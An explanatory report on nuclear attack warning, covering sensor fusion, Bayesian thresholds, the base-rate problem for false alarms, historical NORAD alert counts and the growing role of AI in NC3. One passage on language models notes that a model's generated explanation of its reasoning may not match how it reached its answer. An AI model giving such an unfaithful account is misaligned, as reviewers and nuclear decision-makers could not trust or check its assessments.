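# AI Sensor Fusion and False Positives in Nuclear Warning

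## How a nuclear attack warning is produced and judged

The larger nuclear-armed states watch for missile attack around the clock. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and intelligence agencies monitor an adversary's forces for signs that it may be preparing an attack. Sensor fusion combines data from several such sources into one estimate of what is happening, and operators and leaders see this fused picture.

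Militaries increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. When General Anthony Cotton led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, he spoke of AI giving commanders a unified picture far faster than older methods could, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). A mistake in that picture can be a false positive, which is a report of an attack, or of preparation for one, when there is none, or a false negative, which is a failure to report a real attack.

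Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems and procedures that link warning, leaders and nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its purpose as enabling a president to make informed nuclear decisions that the forces can carry out, whatever the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. These systems must meet the military's "always/never" requirement, which is that the forces must always be able to execute a president's order and must never launch by accident or without one. A launch that a president ordered in good faith on a false warning would not obviously break either half of that rule, so the rule does not remove the need for good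 warning.

Nuclear attack warnings are based on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, usually from infrared satellites and radars. Strategic warning is notice, from wider intelligence, that an attack may be coming. Official usage is looser. STRATCOM has defined strategic warning as notice, anywhere from minutes to days or longer ahead, that hostilities may be imminent, but it also uses "strategic" for the detection of missiles already flying toward North America. Saltini and colleagues likewise use "strategic warning" for missile detection.

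Outsiders know only part of this system. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that significant portions of NC3 are classified and that they inferred the function of some subsystems. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the military's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are also classified. An unusually detailed public source is a September 2011 STRATCOM instruction on missile warning, which the command released with redactions in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026), who directs the research institute that obtained it, cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* that newer rules may have replaced it, but he considers its basic design still relevant.

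### From launch to decision

Suppose an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from a silo in Siberia. While its engines burn, the exhaust gives off strong infrared radiation, which the American satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect within minutes of liftoff. Some of these satellites are in geosynchronous orbits, which match the Earth's rotation, and others are in highly elliptical orbits.

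The data go to a control station in Colorado, where computers and crews turn them into event reports. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction divides the work into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction of flight to separate launches that threaten US interests from the rest. Notification means sending the result to command centers. Discrimination takes a lot of effort because launches are frequent. Hayes writes that an uneventful shift at the Colorado base typically involves between six and 20 missiles, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

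After the engines stop, the missile coasts through space, and large ground radars begin tracking it. These radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Greenland and the United Kingdom, and they cover the main approaches to North America, including the short routes over the Arctic. Their measurements reinforce the satellite report and help show where the missile is going.

A formal rule called dual phenomenology requires two sensor types that use different physical effects to confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service gives radar and infrared satellites as an example. The rule is meant to prevent a fault specific to one technology from producing a warning by itself. To establish whether an attack is under way, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment network combines data from the satellites, the radars, and sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

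Officers then judge the result. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, does this for North America. Its missile and space staff correlate the reports, describe the apparent attack and make a recommendation. NORAD's commander validates and assesses the event and warns both governments. Regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas. Under the 2011 instruction, STRATCOM's commander makes the assessment if a regional commander cannot.

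If the event still looks serious, officials hold a series of conferences over secure lines. Hays describes early conferences to assess the warning data, then a missile attack conference to confirm launch details and coordinate the response as the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and final conferences to oversee the sending of orders. The conferences connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command center. Each follows a script so that participants share the critical facts quickly and complete the required checks.

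The military leaders give the president their assessment and explain the options. The president alone decides whether to launch and, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on launch authority, does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, neither of which can overrule the order. An aide carries prepared war plans in a case nicknamed the "football", and the president proves his identity with codes that he reportedly keeps on a card called the "biscuit". Encrypted messages then go to the bombers, submarines and missile crews. Commanders can recall bombers, but they cannot recall or disable an ICBM after launch.

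### Why a state might launch before impact

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. One argument for it is that a president who waited for the explosions might lose many of the weapons and, more seriously, the ability to order the use of the rest. Missile silos and command centers are at fixed locations that an adversary can target, and a missile from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes. Cold War planners also thought the option deterred attack, because an enemy who expected the silos to be empty when its missiles arrived had less to gain from striking first. Submarines weaken the case for launch on warning, because those at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later.

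The United States keeps the option of a prompt launch but does not disclose how far it relies on it, so that adversaries remain uncertain. Hays distinguishes launching once there is unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, launching after the first detonations ("launch under attack"), and waiting until the whole strike is over before retaliating. US plans contain elements of all three. The Congressional Research Service instead uses "launch under attack" for the prompt option, in which American missiles would leave before most of the incoming warheads exploded.

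Critics of prompt launch point out that the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. They argue that a president without the option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already wait, and that no president or adviser would be likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The second point depends on the warning looking ambiguous to the people who receive it, so it would not apply to a false positive that looked clear and well supported when it reached the conference.

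There is less public evidence about Russia. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that Russia, like the United States, relies on dual phenomenology to confirm an attack before authorizing a retaliatory launch. This implies that Russia keeps the option too.

China appears to be building what the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which the Pentagon considers similar to launch on warning. The Pentagon judges that China probably made progress toward it in 2024. The components resemble the American ones. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. In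 December 2024, Chinese crews fired several ICBMs in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to this kind of counterstrike.

These are one government's estimates of a rival, most of them qualified with "probably". Korda and colleagues, who monitor the silo fields on commercial satellite images, have not found enough evidence to corroborate the loading, although the Pentagon may be drawing on intercepted communications or human sources. China also maintains its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. It could launch on a correct warning without breaking that pledge, because the enemy would already have fired, but if the warning were false, China would be the first user, even if its leaders believed they were under attack.

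### Faster, less certain warning for forces abroad

US commanders in overseas theaters (military regions such as Europe or the Pacific) also receive missile warnings. Short-range missiles arrive so soon that a report held back for confirmation may be useless. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction therefore has crews send the earliest possible report and accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports." Theater commanders call this "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, by contrast, the instruction requires warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous.

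The difference makes sense given what each warning is for. Theater warnings mainly serve passive defense, such as moving people into shelter, and a false one may cause little more than an interruption. A false warning of attack on North America could lead to a nuclear launch. STRATCOM acknowledges in the instruction that crews can adjust the tradeoff between catching real events and issuing mistaken reports, but can never eliminate mistaken reports.

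According to the instruction, small ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received satellite data directly, without waiting for processing in the United States. The station reporting a launch opened a voice conference and announced the country of origin and, where local plans called for it, the areas at risk. A central Missile Warning Center listened in and worked out whether the event was real. It gave users a worst case in the meantime and pointed out any information it knew to be false. In peacetime, an operator had to take two separate actions to release a warning message, to prevent one being sent by mistake. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce that to one.

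Theater warning and warning for North America are formally separate systems, but they use the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations. Hayes argues that a fault in the shared equipment could therefore affect both. He also worries that a regional error could now spread through a centralized network in seconds or minutes, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s might have contained it. This is his impression from reading the procedures, and he cites no case of it happening.

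### Three kinds of error

A warning can be false for different reasons. The simplest is a wrong detection, in which the system registers a launch that did not take place. Solar glare or interference may resemble a rocket plume closely enough that the software or the operator releases a report. STRATCOM calls this a "false report" and requires the crew to cancel it at once.

A mistake in how software or people combine correct detections is harder to spot, because every sensor has worked properly. The 2011 instruction gives a small example, the "double release", in which one station reports a single real missile under two track numbers. The communications network can also create duplicates, because the military sends each sensor message over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. If software failed to delete the second copy at the processing center, one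 missile could appear as two. Matching a real heat signature to an unrelated radar track would be a more serious mistake of the same type.

The remaining kind is a wrong judgment of intent, in which people have an accurate picture of an event but mistake its purpose. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed ICBM about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. According to the Department of Defense, China notified the United States and France beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines. A sensor report that an ICBM had left China would have been accurate. Washington knew from the advance notice that the launch was a test, which no satellite could have shown. STRATCOM's categories would not have shown it either, because they sort missiles by what they could threaten, regardless of why they were fired.

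Intent matters even more in strategic warning, where there may be no missile to track. In Hays's fictional crisis, Russia disperses its mobile ICBMs from their bases. A government might do that because it planned to attack or because it feared being attacked.

A second sensor can expose a wrong detection, but it does little to correct a wrong judgment of intent, because both sensors would correctly report the same launch. Nobody outside government can say how often any of these errors occurs. Hayes found no current public figures on how many events the American system detects and dismisses each day.

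## How sensor fusion works and where AI enters it

When a satellite and a radar observe the same missile, the satellite records a bright spot of infrared light and the direction it came from, while the radar records the missile's distance, direction and speed. Fusion software has to establish that both sets of data describe one missile, estimate where it is going, and show the result as a single track. It does this in stages, and an error at an early stage carries over into later ones.

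### From detections to an estimate of intent

The software starts by putting all the measurements on a common clock and map. One satellite cannot fix a missile's position, because the heat source could lie anywhere along the satellite's line of sight. The software therefore needs a second satellite or an assumption about how missiles climb. If two sensors' clocks disagree by one second, a single ICBM will appear at two points about seven kilometers apart when its engines stop, because it travels that far each second.

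The software then decides which detections belong to the same object, a step called association. It typically predicts where each known object should be by now, draws a region around that point to allow for measurement error, and considers only the detections inside the region. This is easy with one missile in an empty sky. With ten objects and ten new detections, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them, so the software rules out unlikely pairings early or keeps several possibilities until later measurements allow it to choose between them. The "double release" in STRATCOM's instruction, in which one missile appears under two track numbers, is an association error. The software can also merge two missiles into one.

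Once it has matched the detections, the software estimates the object's path, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the last known position and speed, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement, depending on how accurate each source is supposed to be. If the satellite's position is typically off by ten kilometers and the radar's by one, the filter gives the radar 100 times the weight, because weight is inversely proportional to the square of the error. This works well when the error figures are right, but if a radar has drifted out of calibration and the filter still assumes an error of one kilometer, the estimate will shift toward the radar's incorrect position.

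The system then classifies what was launched, using the brightness of the plume, the length of the burn, the rocket's speed and the shape of its path to help distinguish an ICBM from a shorter-range missile or a rocket carrying a satellite. Later in the flight, it uses radar to help distinguish the warhead from decoys and debris.

The last stage is estimating intent, which no sensor measures. An analyst or a program has to infer it from the number of launches, their apparent targets, the movements of other forces, the state of relations between the governments and similar evidence. This inference depends on a theory of how the adversary behaves, whereas the earlier stages depend mostly on physics.

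### What the software keeps and what it discards

Designers can combine data as raw signals, extracted features or each sensor's conclusions. Fusing raw signals preserves the most information. A plume slightly too dim for the satellite's detection threshold and an echo slightly too weak for the radar's could be convincing together. But the method requires a lot of communications capacity and very precise alignment. It also makes the sources harder to separate afterward, so an operator may not easily be able to tell what the radar alone would have shown.

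In feature-level fusion, each sensor's own processor extracts a few measurements, such as brightness, direction and speed, and passes on only those. This leaves much less data to send and process, but the fusion software receives only what the designers thought worth extracting. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who manages missile-warning ground systems for the US Space Force, described a related loss to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, saying that some of the data that crews had sorted in the past may contain traces of interest to other missions.

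Verdict-level fusion discards more information, because each sensor system classifies its own data and reports only "launch" or "no launch". A plume that barely crosses the detection threshold is reported the same way as one that crosses it by a wide margin. But people can easily compare the verdicts and see which sensor differed. Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, works at this level. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system automatically classifies and escalates initial alerts using preset thresholds.

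### The explicit rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the correct way to combine several pieces of evidence:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …**

The prior odds express the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was judged to be before the new evidence arrived. The posterior odds are the odds after that evidence is taken into account. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether an attack is under way, the satellite's report doesn't help predict the radar's. If one fault could mislead both, the multiplication counts the same evidence twice.

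Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000. A satellite then reports a launch, with a likelihood ratio of 50, and the odds rise to 1 to 20,000. A radar report with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 200. Together, the two reports multiply the odds of an attack by 5,000, but its probability is still only about 0.5 percent.

*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) shows how a fusion center should combine sensor reports when each sensor sends only a "yes" or "no." The center weights each report by how often that sensor detects real events and how often it raises false alarms. The weights are logarithms of likelihood ratios, so adding them has the same effect as multiplying the ratios. A "no" also receives a weight, because a good sensor's failure to detect anything is evidence against an attack.

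Imagine that both sensors detect 90 percent of real attacks, and that when there is no attack the satellite gives a false alarm 1.8 percent of the time and the radar 0.9 percent. These figures produce the ratios of 50 and 100 used above, and they also give a value for silence:

| Satellite | Radar | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch | 5,000 | 1 to 200 |
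| No launch | Launch | about 10 | about 1 to 98,000 |
| Launch | No launch | about 5 | about 1 to 198,000 |
| No launch | No launch | about 0.01 | about 1 to 97 million |

Under Chair and Varshney's rule, the system declares an attack when the total evidence makes one more likely than not. With these numbers, it would not declare an attack even if both sensors reported a launch. The rule treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, but designers who considered a miss worse could lower the threshold.

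People can see every part of such a rule, so an officer who doubts the satellite's ratio of 50 can replace it with 10 and see the odds fall from 1:200 to 1:1,000. But somebody has to supply the numbers, and the result can be no more reliable than they are.

### When a neural network learns the combination

A neural network is a program with a large number of adjustable numerical weights. Engineers give it examples with the right answers, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network's answers are close to the right ones. A network for missile warning could take in the plume's brightness, the radar track, the angle of the sun and many other inputs, and return a score for how likely an attack is.

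This approach spares engineers from writing down a likelihood ratio for each source or assuming that the sources are independent. If a certain type of solar glint appears only at certain hours and never comes with a radar echo, the network can learn this from examples even if no engineer thought of it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that networks with many layers are better at recognizing complex patterns, including acoustic and electromagnetic signatures.

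They also note that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They associate these qualities with "deterministic" systems, in which the same input always produces the same output. A trained network with fixed weights can usually meet that condition, but its reasoning is hard to trace because the effect of a satellite report depends on everything else in the input. Engineers can change one input and see how the score changes, but this explains only the case they tried.

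The prior probability is also harder to find. If engineers train a network on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, its scores will reflect prior odds of 1 to 1. Given the two launch reports in the example, such a network, if well trained, would put the probability of an attack at 99.98 percent, while Bayes' rule with the original prior gives 0.5 percent. Engineers who know the training mix can correct for it, but an operator who sees only the score cannot tell whether they have.

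### When a language model merges written reports

Much of the intelligence behind strategic warning is text, such as summaries of intercepted messages, descriptions of satellite images and diplomatic cables. A large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text, can read thousands of these documents and write one assessment. It is therefore used mainly in the last stage of fusion, where people estimate intent.

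The assessment has no visible prior or likelihood ratios, so if it describes an attack as "probable", a reviewer cannot trace that word to a calculation. Two reports that go back to the same informant can look like separate confirmation, and a qualification in an original document may be lost in the summary. Links to the sources help a reviewer check what the model wrote, but finding what it omitted requires reading the originals, which takes the time the model was meant to save. The model can also generate an explanation of its reasoning, but that explanation may not match how it arrived at the answer.

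In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considered the language models of the time too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity. He asks leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributed to an assessment used to develop nuclear options. Otherwise, he warns, text generated for an unrelated purpose could enter nuclear planning without attribution.

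### What American missile warning uses today

Missile warning has relied on automation from the start. Hays traces it to the SAGE air defense network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data, and to the early missile warning radars, which filtered clutter automatically. By the 1970s, American warning satellites automatically recognized missile plumes by their infrared signatures. Mishra and Reiner describe present early-warning systems as "rule-based AI" that identifies a launch and its trajectory and sends the result to human operators to validate. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026), Agahi still called the existing systems semi-automated and wrote that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

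The software that performs fusion is changing, however. The Space Force is replacing its ground software for missile warning with a program called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Sodders, who works in public affairs for the Space Force command developing it, reports that the older systems kept much of their data separate and that FORGE will process all of it centrally. FORGE already handles data from two generations of infrared satellites. Next, it will add large groups of satellites in lower orbits, which should be able to track maneuvering hypersonic weapons that now disappear from view after their engines burn out. The old system could not handle the volume of data from these satellites. Program managers also plan to add data from the large early-warning radars so that the software can correlate a satellite detection with a radar track.

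Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's data processing for use by one warning squadron in Colorado on September 23, 2025. According to Sodders, by early 2027 the program should support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock national watch. She does not mention AI, but FORGE is modular so that the Space Force can replace parts of the software as technology develops, and a trained model could be one of the replacements.

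AI is closer to operational use in related systems. NORAD's Pathfinder tool fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. According to Mishra and Reiner, operators can now assess threats faster than when NORAD kept these data in separate systems and could not view them together. Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to help distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion in warning systems to reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. They infer this from official documents and the work of research centers, not from a fielded system.

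### Joint command systems and the January 2026 strategy

The US military has moved faster in conventional operations. Its plan for linking all the services, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, place AI at the center of "make sense", where software takes in, organizes and analyzes information for commanders. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Hays says the newer version of the plan, which includes allies, focuses on conventional operations, but he considers its tools for threat detection and information sharing directly relevant to NC3.

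The Maven Smart System, which is already in use, grew out of a 2017 project to analyze surveillance imagery. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a tactical platform built to analyze and fuse sensor data and detect objects in real time. Golden Dome is a planned missile defense of the United States. General Guetlein, who heads it, says in Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* that his priority is a unified command and control network linked to existing systems. Such a network could route more of the data on incoming missiles through shared software.

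In January 2026 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy that calls for speed in nearly every area. The department wants new commercial AI models available to the military within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed, and it created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It also orders its intelligence agencies to open their data to AI.

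The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it refers to classified annexes, so the omission proves little about nuclear plans. A 30-day cycle would suit fusion software for nuclear warning poorly, because each new model could weight the same evidence differently and engineers would have to retest the software.

The strategy could affect warning indirectly through one of its projects, Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The project's partners are the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, not STRATCOM. But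 the Pacific and European commands watch Chinese and Russian forces, and what they see also matters in judging whether a nuclear attack may be coming.

### Has AI entered NC3?

STRATCOM has become more open about its interest in AI. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, mentioned new technologies for displaying and analyzing information but did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of opportunities to move toward adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers the fused picture. What the promise requires is less clear, since an operator who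 passed on an AI-generated picture without being able to check it would still be in the loop.

Six months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But in September 2026, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise.

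The two statements were made a year apart, during rapid adoption of AI, but they differ mainly in what they cover. Shanahan was referring to direct integration into the formal command system. Williams includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. Shanahan expected AI to spread through those areas too, and called its indirect integration into systems next to NC3 "all but certain". Neither names an AI model that now performs fusion inside the American attack warning network.

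Shanahan's claim about intentions still looks too strong beside Cotton's testimony, which at least expressed an interest in bringing AI into nuclear systems. Hays says more carefully that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Saltini and colleagues go furthest and think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That work is weak evidence about warning, because the laboratories do research and do not operate the warning network. The definition of AI also causes confusion, because anyone who counts rule-based software as AI, as Mishra and Reiner do, can correctly say that AI has been part of nuclear warning for decades.

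Less is public about China. In its 2023 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon described a Chinese concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network using big data and AI would find weak points in US forces for Chinese forces to strike. This is fusion for conventional war and does not establish that China uses AI in nuclear warning. Saltini and colleagues point out that China has a simpler NC3 system with little Cold War hardware to adapt, so it could introduce new technology quickly. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is nonbinding and leaves both countries free to use AI to assemble the information on which a leader would base that judgment.

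Even if a state kept AI out of NC3 altogether, AI could still affect it, because many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces and take in information from outside. Shanahan is particularly concerned that the people making a nuclear decision might not know that AI had shaped the information they were looking at.

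## False positives when real attacks are almost unknown

Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm, whether people or software combine it. In 1980 American warning satellites compared each infrared signal with those of earlier Soviet launches, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could produce similar signals. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of false alerts that year. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that the system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping its operators with irrelevant reports, a balance they called "a continuing problem."

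### Setting the threshold

A detection threshold is the score above which a system reports an event. Suppose that software scores every bright spot for its resemblance to a missile plume. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless events and 4 for launches. The curves overlap, so a few harmless events score higher than a few launches. With the threshold at 2, the system misses 2.3 percent of launches and reports 2.3 percent of harmless events as launches. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the misses to about 0.1 percent but raises the false positives to 16 percent. Raising it to 3 swaps these two rates.

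With a given sensor, designers can reduce one error only by increasing the other. STRATCOM chose between them when it accepted more false reports in theater warning than in warning for North America. Because of this tradeoff, a claim that a new system catches more attacks means little without its false positive rate (the share of harmless events that it reports as attacks) at the same setting. Reducing both errors requires better measurements, which move the two curves apart. If launches averaged 6 instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would hold both errors to about 0.1 percent.

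### Why nearly every alarm is false

A hypothetical warning system examines 1,000 suspicious events a year. It wrongly reports one harmless event in 10,000 as an attack, and it detects 99 percent of real attacks. In this example, the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

On average, the system will produce 0.1 false alarms a year, or one every ten years, and about 0.0001 true alarms a year, or one every 10,000 years. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real, even though the system judges 9,999 out of 10,000 harmless events correctly. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that any one event is an attack are 1 to 10 million, and multiplying them by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 9,900 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 1,000.

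| Case | False alarms per year | True alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| False positive rate ten times lower | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Attack 100 times more likely | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Both changes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

Improving detection from 99 to 100 percent would hardly change any of these figures.

People often judge a test result by the test's accuracy alone and overlook how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people, only about one person in 100 who tests positive is ill. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding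 of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

Specialists also fall for the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a machine-learning system for detecting malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later attributed to the fallacy. They chose not to reduce the false-positive rate much further because the system would have missed more real intrusions, and preferred to have analysts review the extra alarms. People check nuclear warnings too, but they have only minutes to do it, and the consequences of a mistake are far worse.

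Astronomers face a similar problem with supernovae. *SNEWS* describes a network of detectors that alerts observatories to a nearby supernova. Its designers weighed the extra sensitivity of lower thresholds against the wasted effort and lost credibility from false alerts, and settled on one false alarm a century, the same rate as in the second row of the table. Astronomers expect a few supernovae in our galaxy each century, so most of the network's alarms should be real, whereas a nuclear warning system with the same false alarm rate would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

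### When the strategic picture is wrong

The third row of the table shows how much depends on the prior probability, which officers have relied on in practice. During a false alarm in November 1979, people were skeptical from the start because tension between Washington and Moscow was low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. *Man and Machine* (2013) retells an anecdote about an alarm in October 1960 that supposedly meant a 99.9 percent likelihood of attack. People doubted it partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. A figure like 99.9 percent can be trusted only if whoever calculated it took such facts into account.

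Leaders can reasonably take an alarm more seriously when the danger of war has grown, but they learn about that danger from strategic warning, which can be mistaken. Suppose a fused intelligence picture wrongly convinces them that an attack within the year is as likely as not. Even with satellites and radars working as well as before, and the other figures in the example unchanged, they would judge the next alarm 83 percent likely to be real. The actual chance would still be about one in 1,000.

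NORAD's Cold War procedures made this combination especially dangerous. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment, so alarming intelligence and one false sensor report could have been enough to convince NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

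Blair also found that NORAD was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Such a rule lowers the threshold for an alarm just as an attack becomes more likely. If a crisis made an attack 100 times more likely but looser rules also made false positives ten times more common, an alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. An officer who accounted for the crisis but not the looser rules would put the chance at 9 percent. NORAD's current method of weighing strategic intelligence is not public.

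### How often the American system raised alarms

The best public figures are more than 40 years old. When a sensor reported something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference to compare their data. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Some of the routine ones took place only because crews had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings.

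If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There were four in those 18 months. The causes were a rocket body falling out of orbit, simulated data in a live computer, a Soviet submarine exercise, and a faulty chip. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

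The system screened out nearly all of its false positives at a low level, and people caught the rest. Hart and Goldwater investigated the June 1980 incidents and concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, though they expected more false alerts. The State Department adviser Marshal Shulman, however, complained of a "complacency" about handling them. His concern was reasonable, because crews who have dismissed hundreds of alarms may be slower to believe a real one.

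The counts are incomplete. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers and communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of these failures before June 1980. The counts also don't show what is normal now. The yearly number of conferences about possible threats varied from 43 to 255 between 1977 and 1983, and Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

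### Estimating the risk of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues used the counts from 1977 to 1983 to estimate the likelihood of what they call inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches nuclear weapons in what it believes is retaliation.

They began with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it. For inadvertent war to start in a calm period, for example, a false alarm must be serious enough to prompt a threat assessment conference, officers must decide to take it to the national leader, and the leader must decide to launch. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor may also reach the leader if nobody resolves it in time. The tree has a separate branch for a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like the start of an attack.

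The authors treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning the alarms occur independently and at a constant average rate. They multiplied that rate by the probability of each later step to get a yearly rate of inadvertent war. They did not know most of these probabilities, so they gave each one a range and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations of values. For the chance that a US-Russian crisis begins in a given year, they used a range of 0 to 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely, based largely on the single example of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

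The mean estimate was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war per year, and the median was 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 0.02 to 7 percent. About half of the mean risk came from calm periods. Assuming that no leader would launch on a false alarm in calm periods lowered the mean to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent.

Much of the estimate rests on guesses about what leaders would do. No American or Russian leader is known to have launched on a false alarm, and the authors knew of only one who had explicitly considered it, in Russia in 1995. They used that single decision not to launch to derive a range for the chance of launch in calm times, which averages one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages one in two. If the chance in calm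 times is closer to one in 100, that part of the estimate would fall by a factor of about 30.

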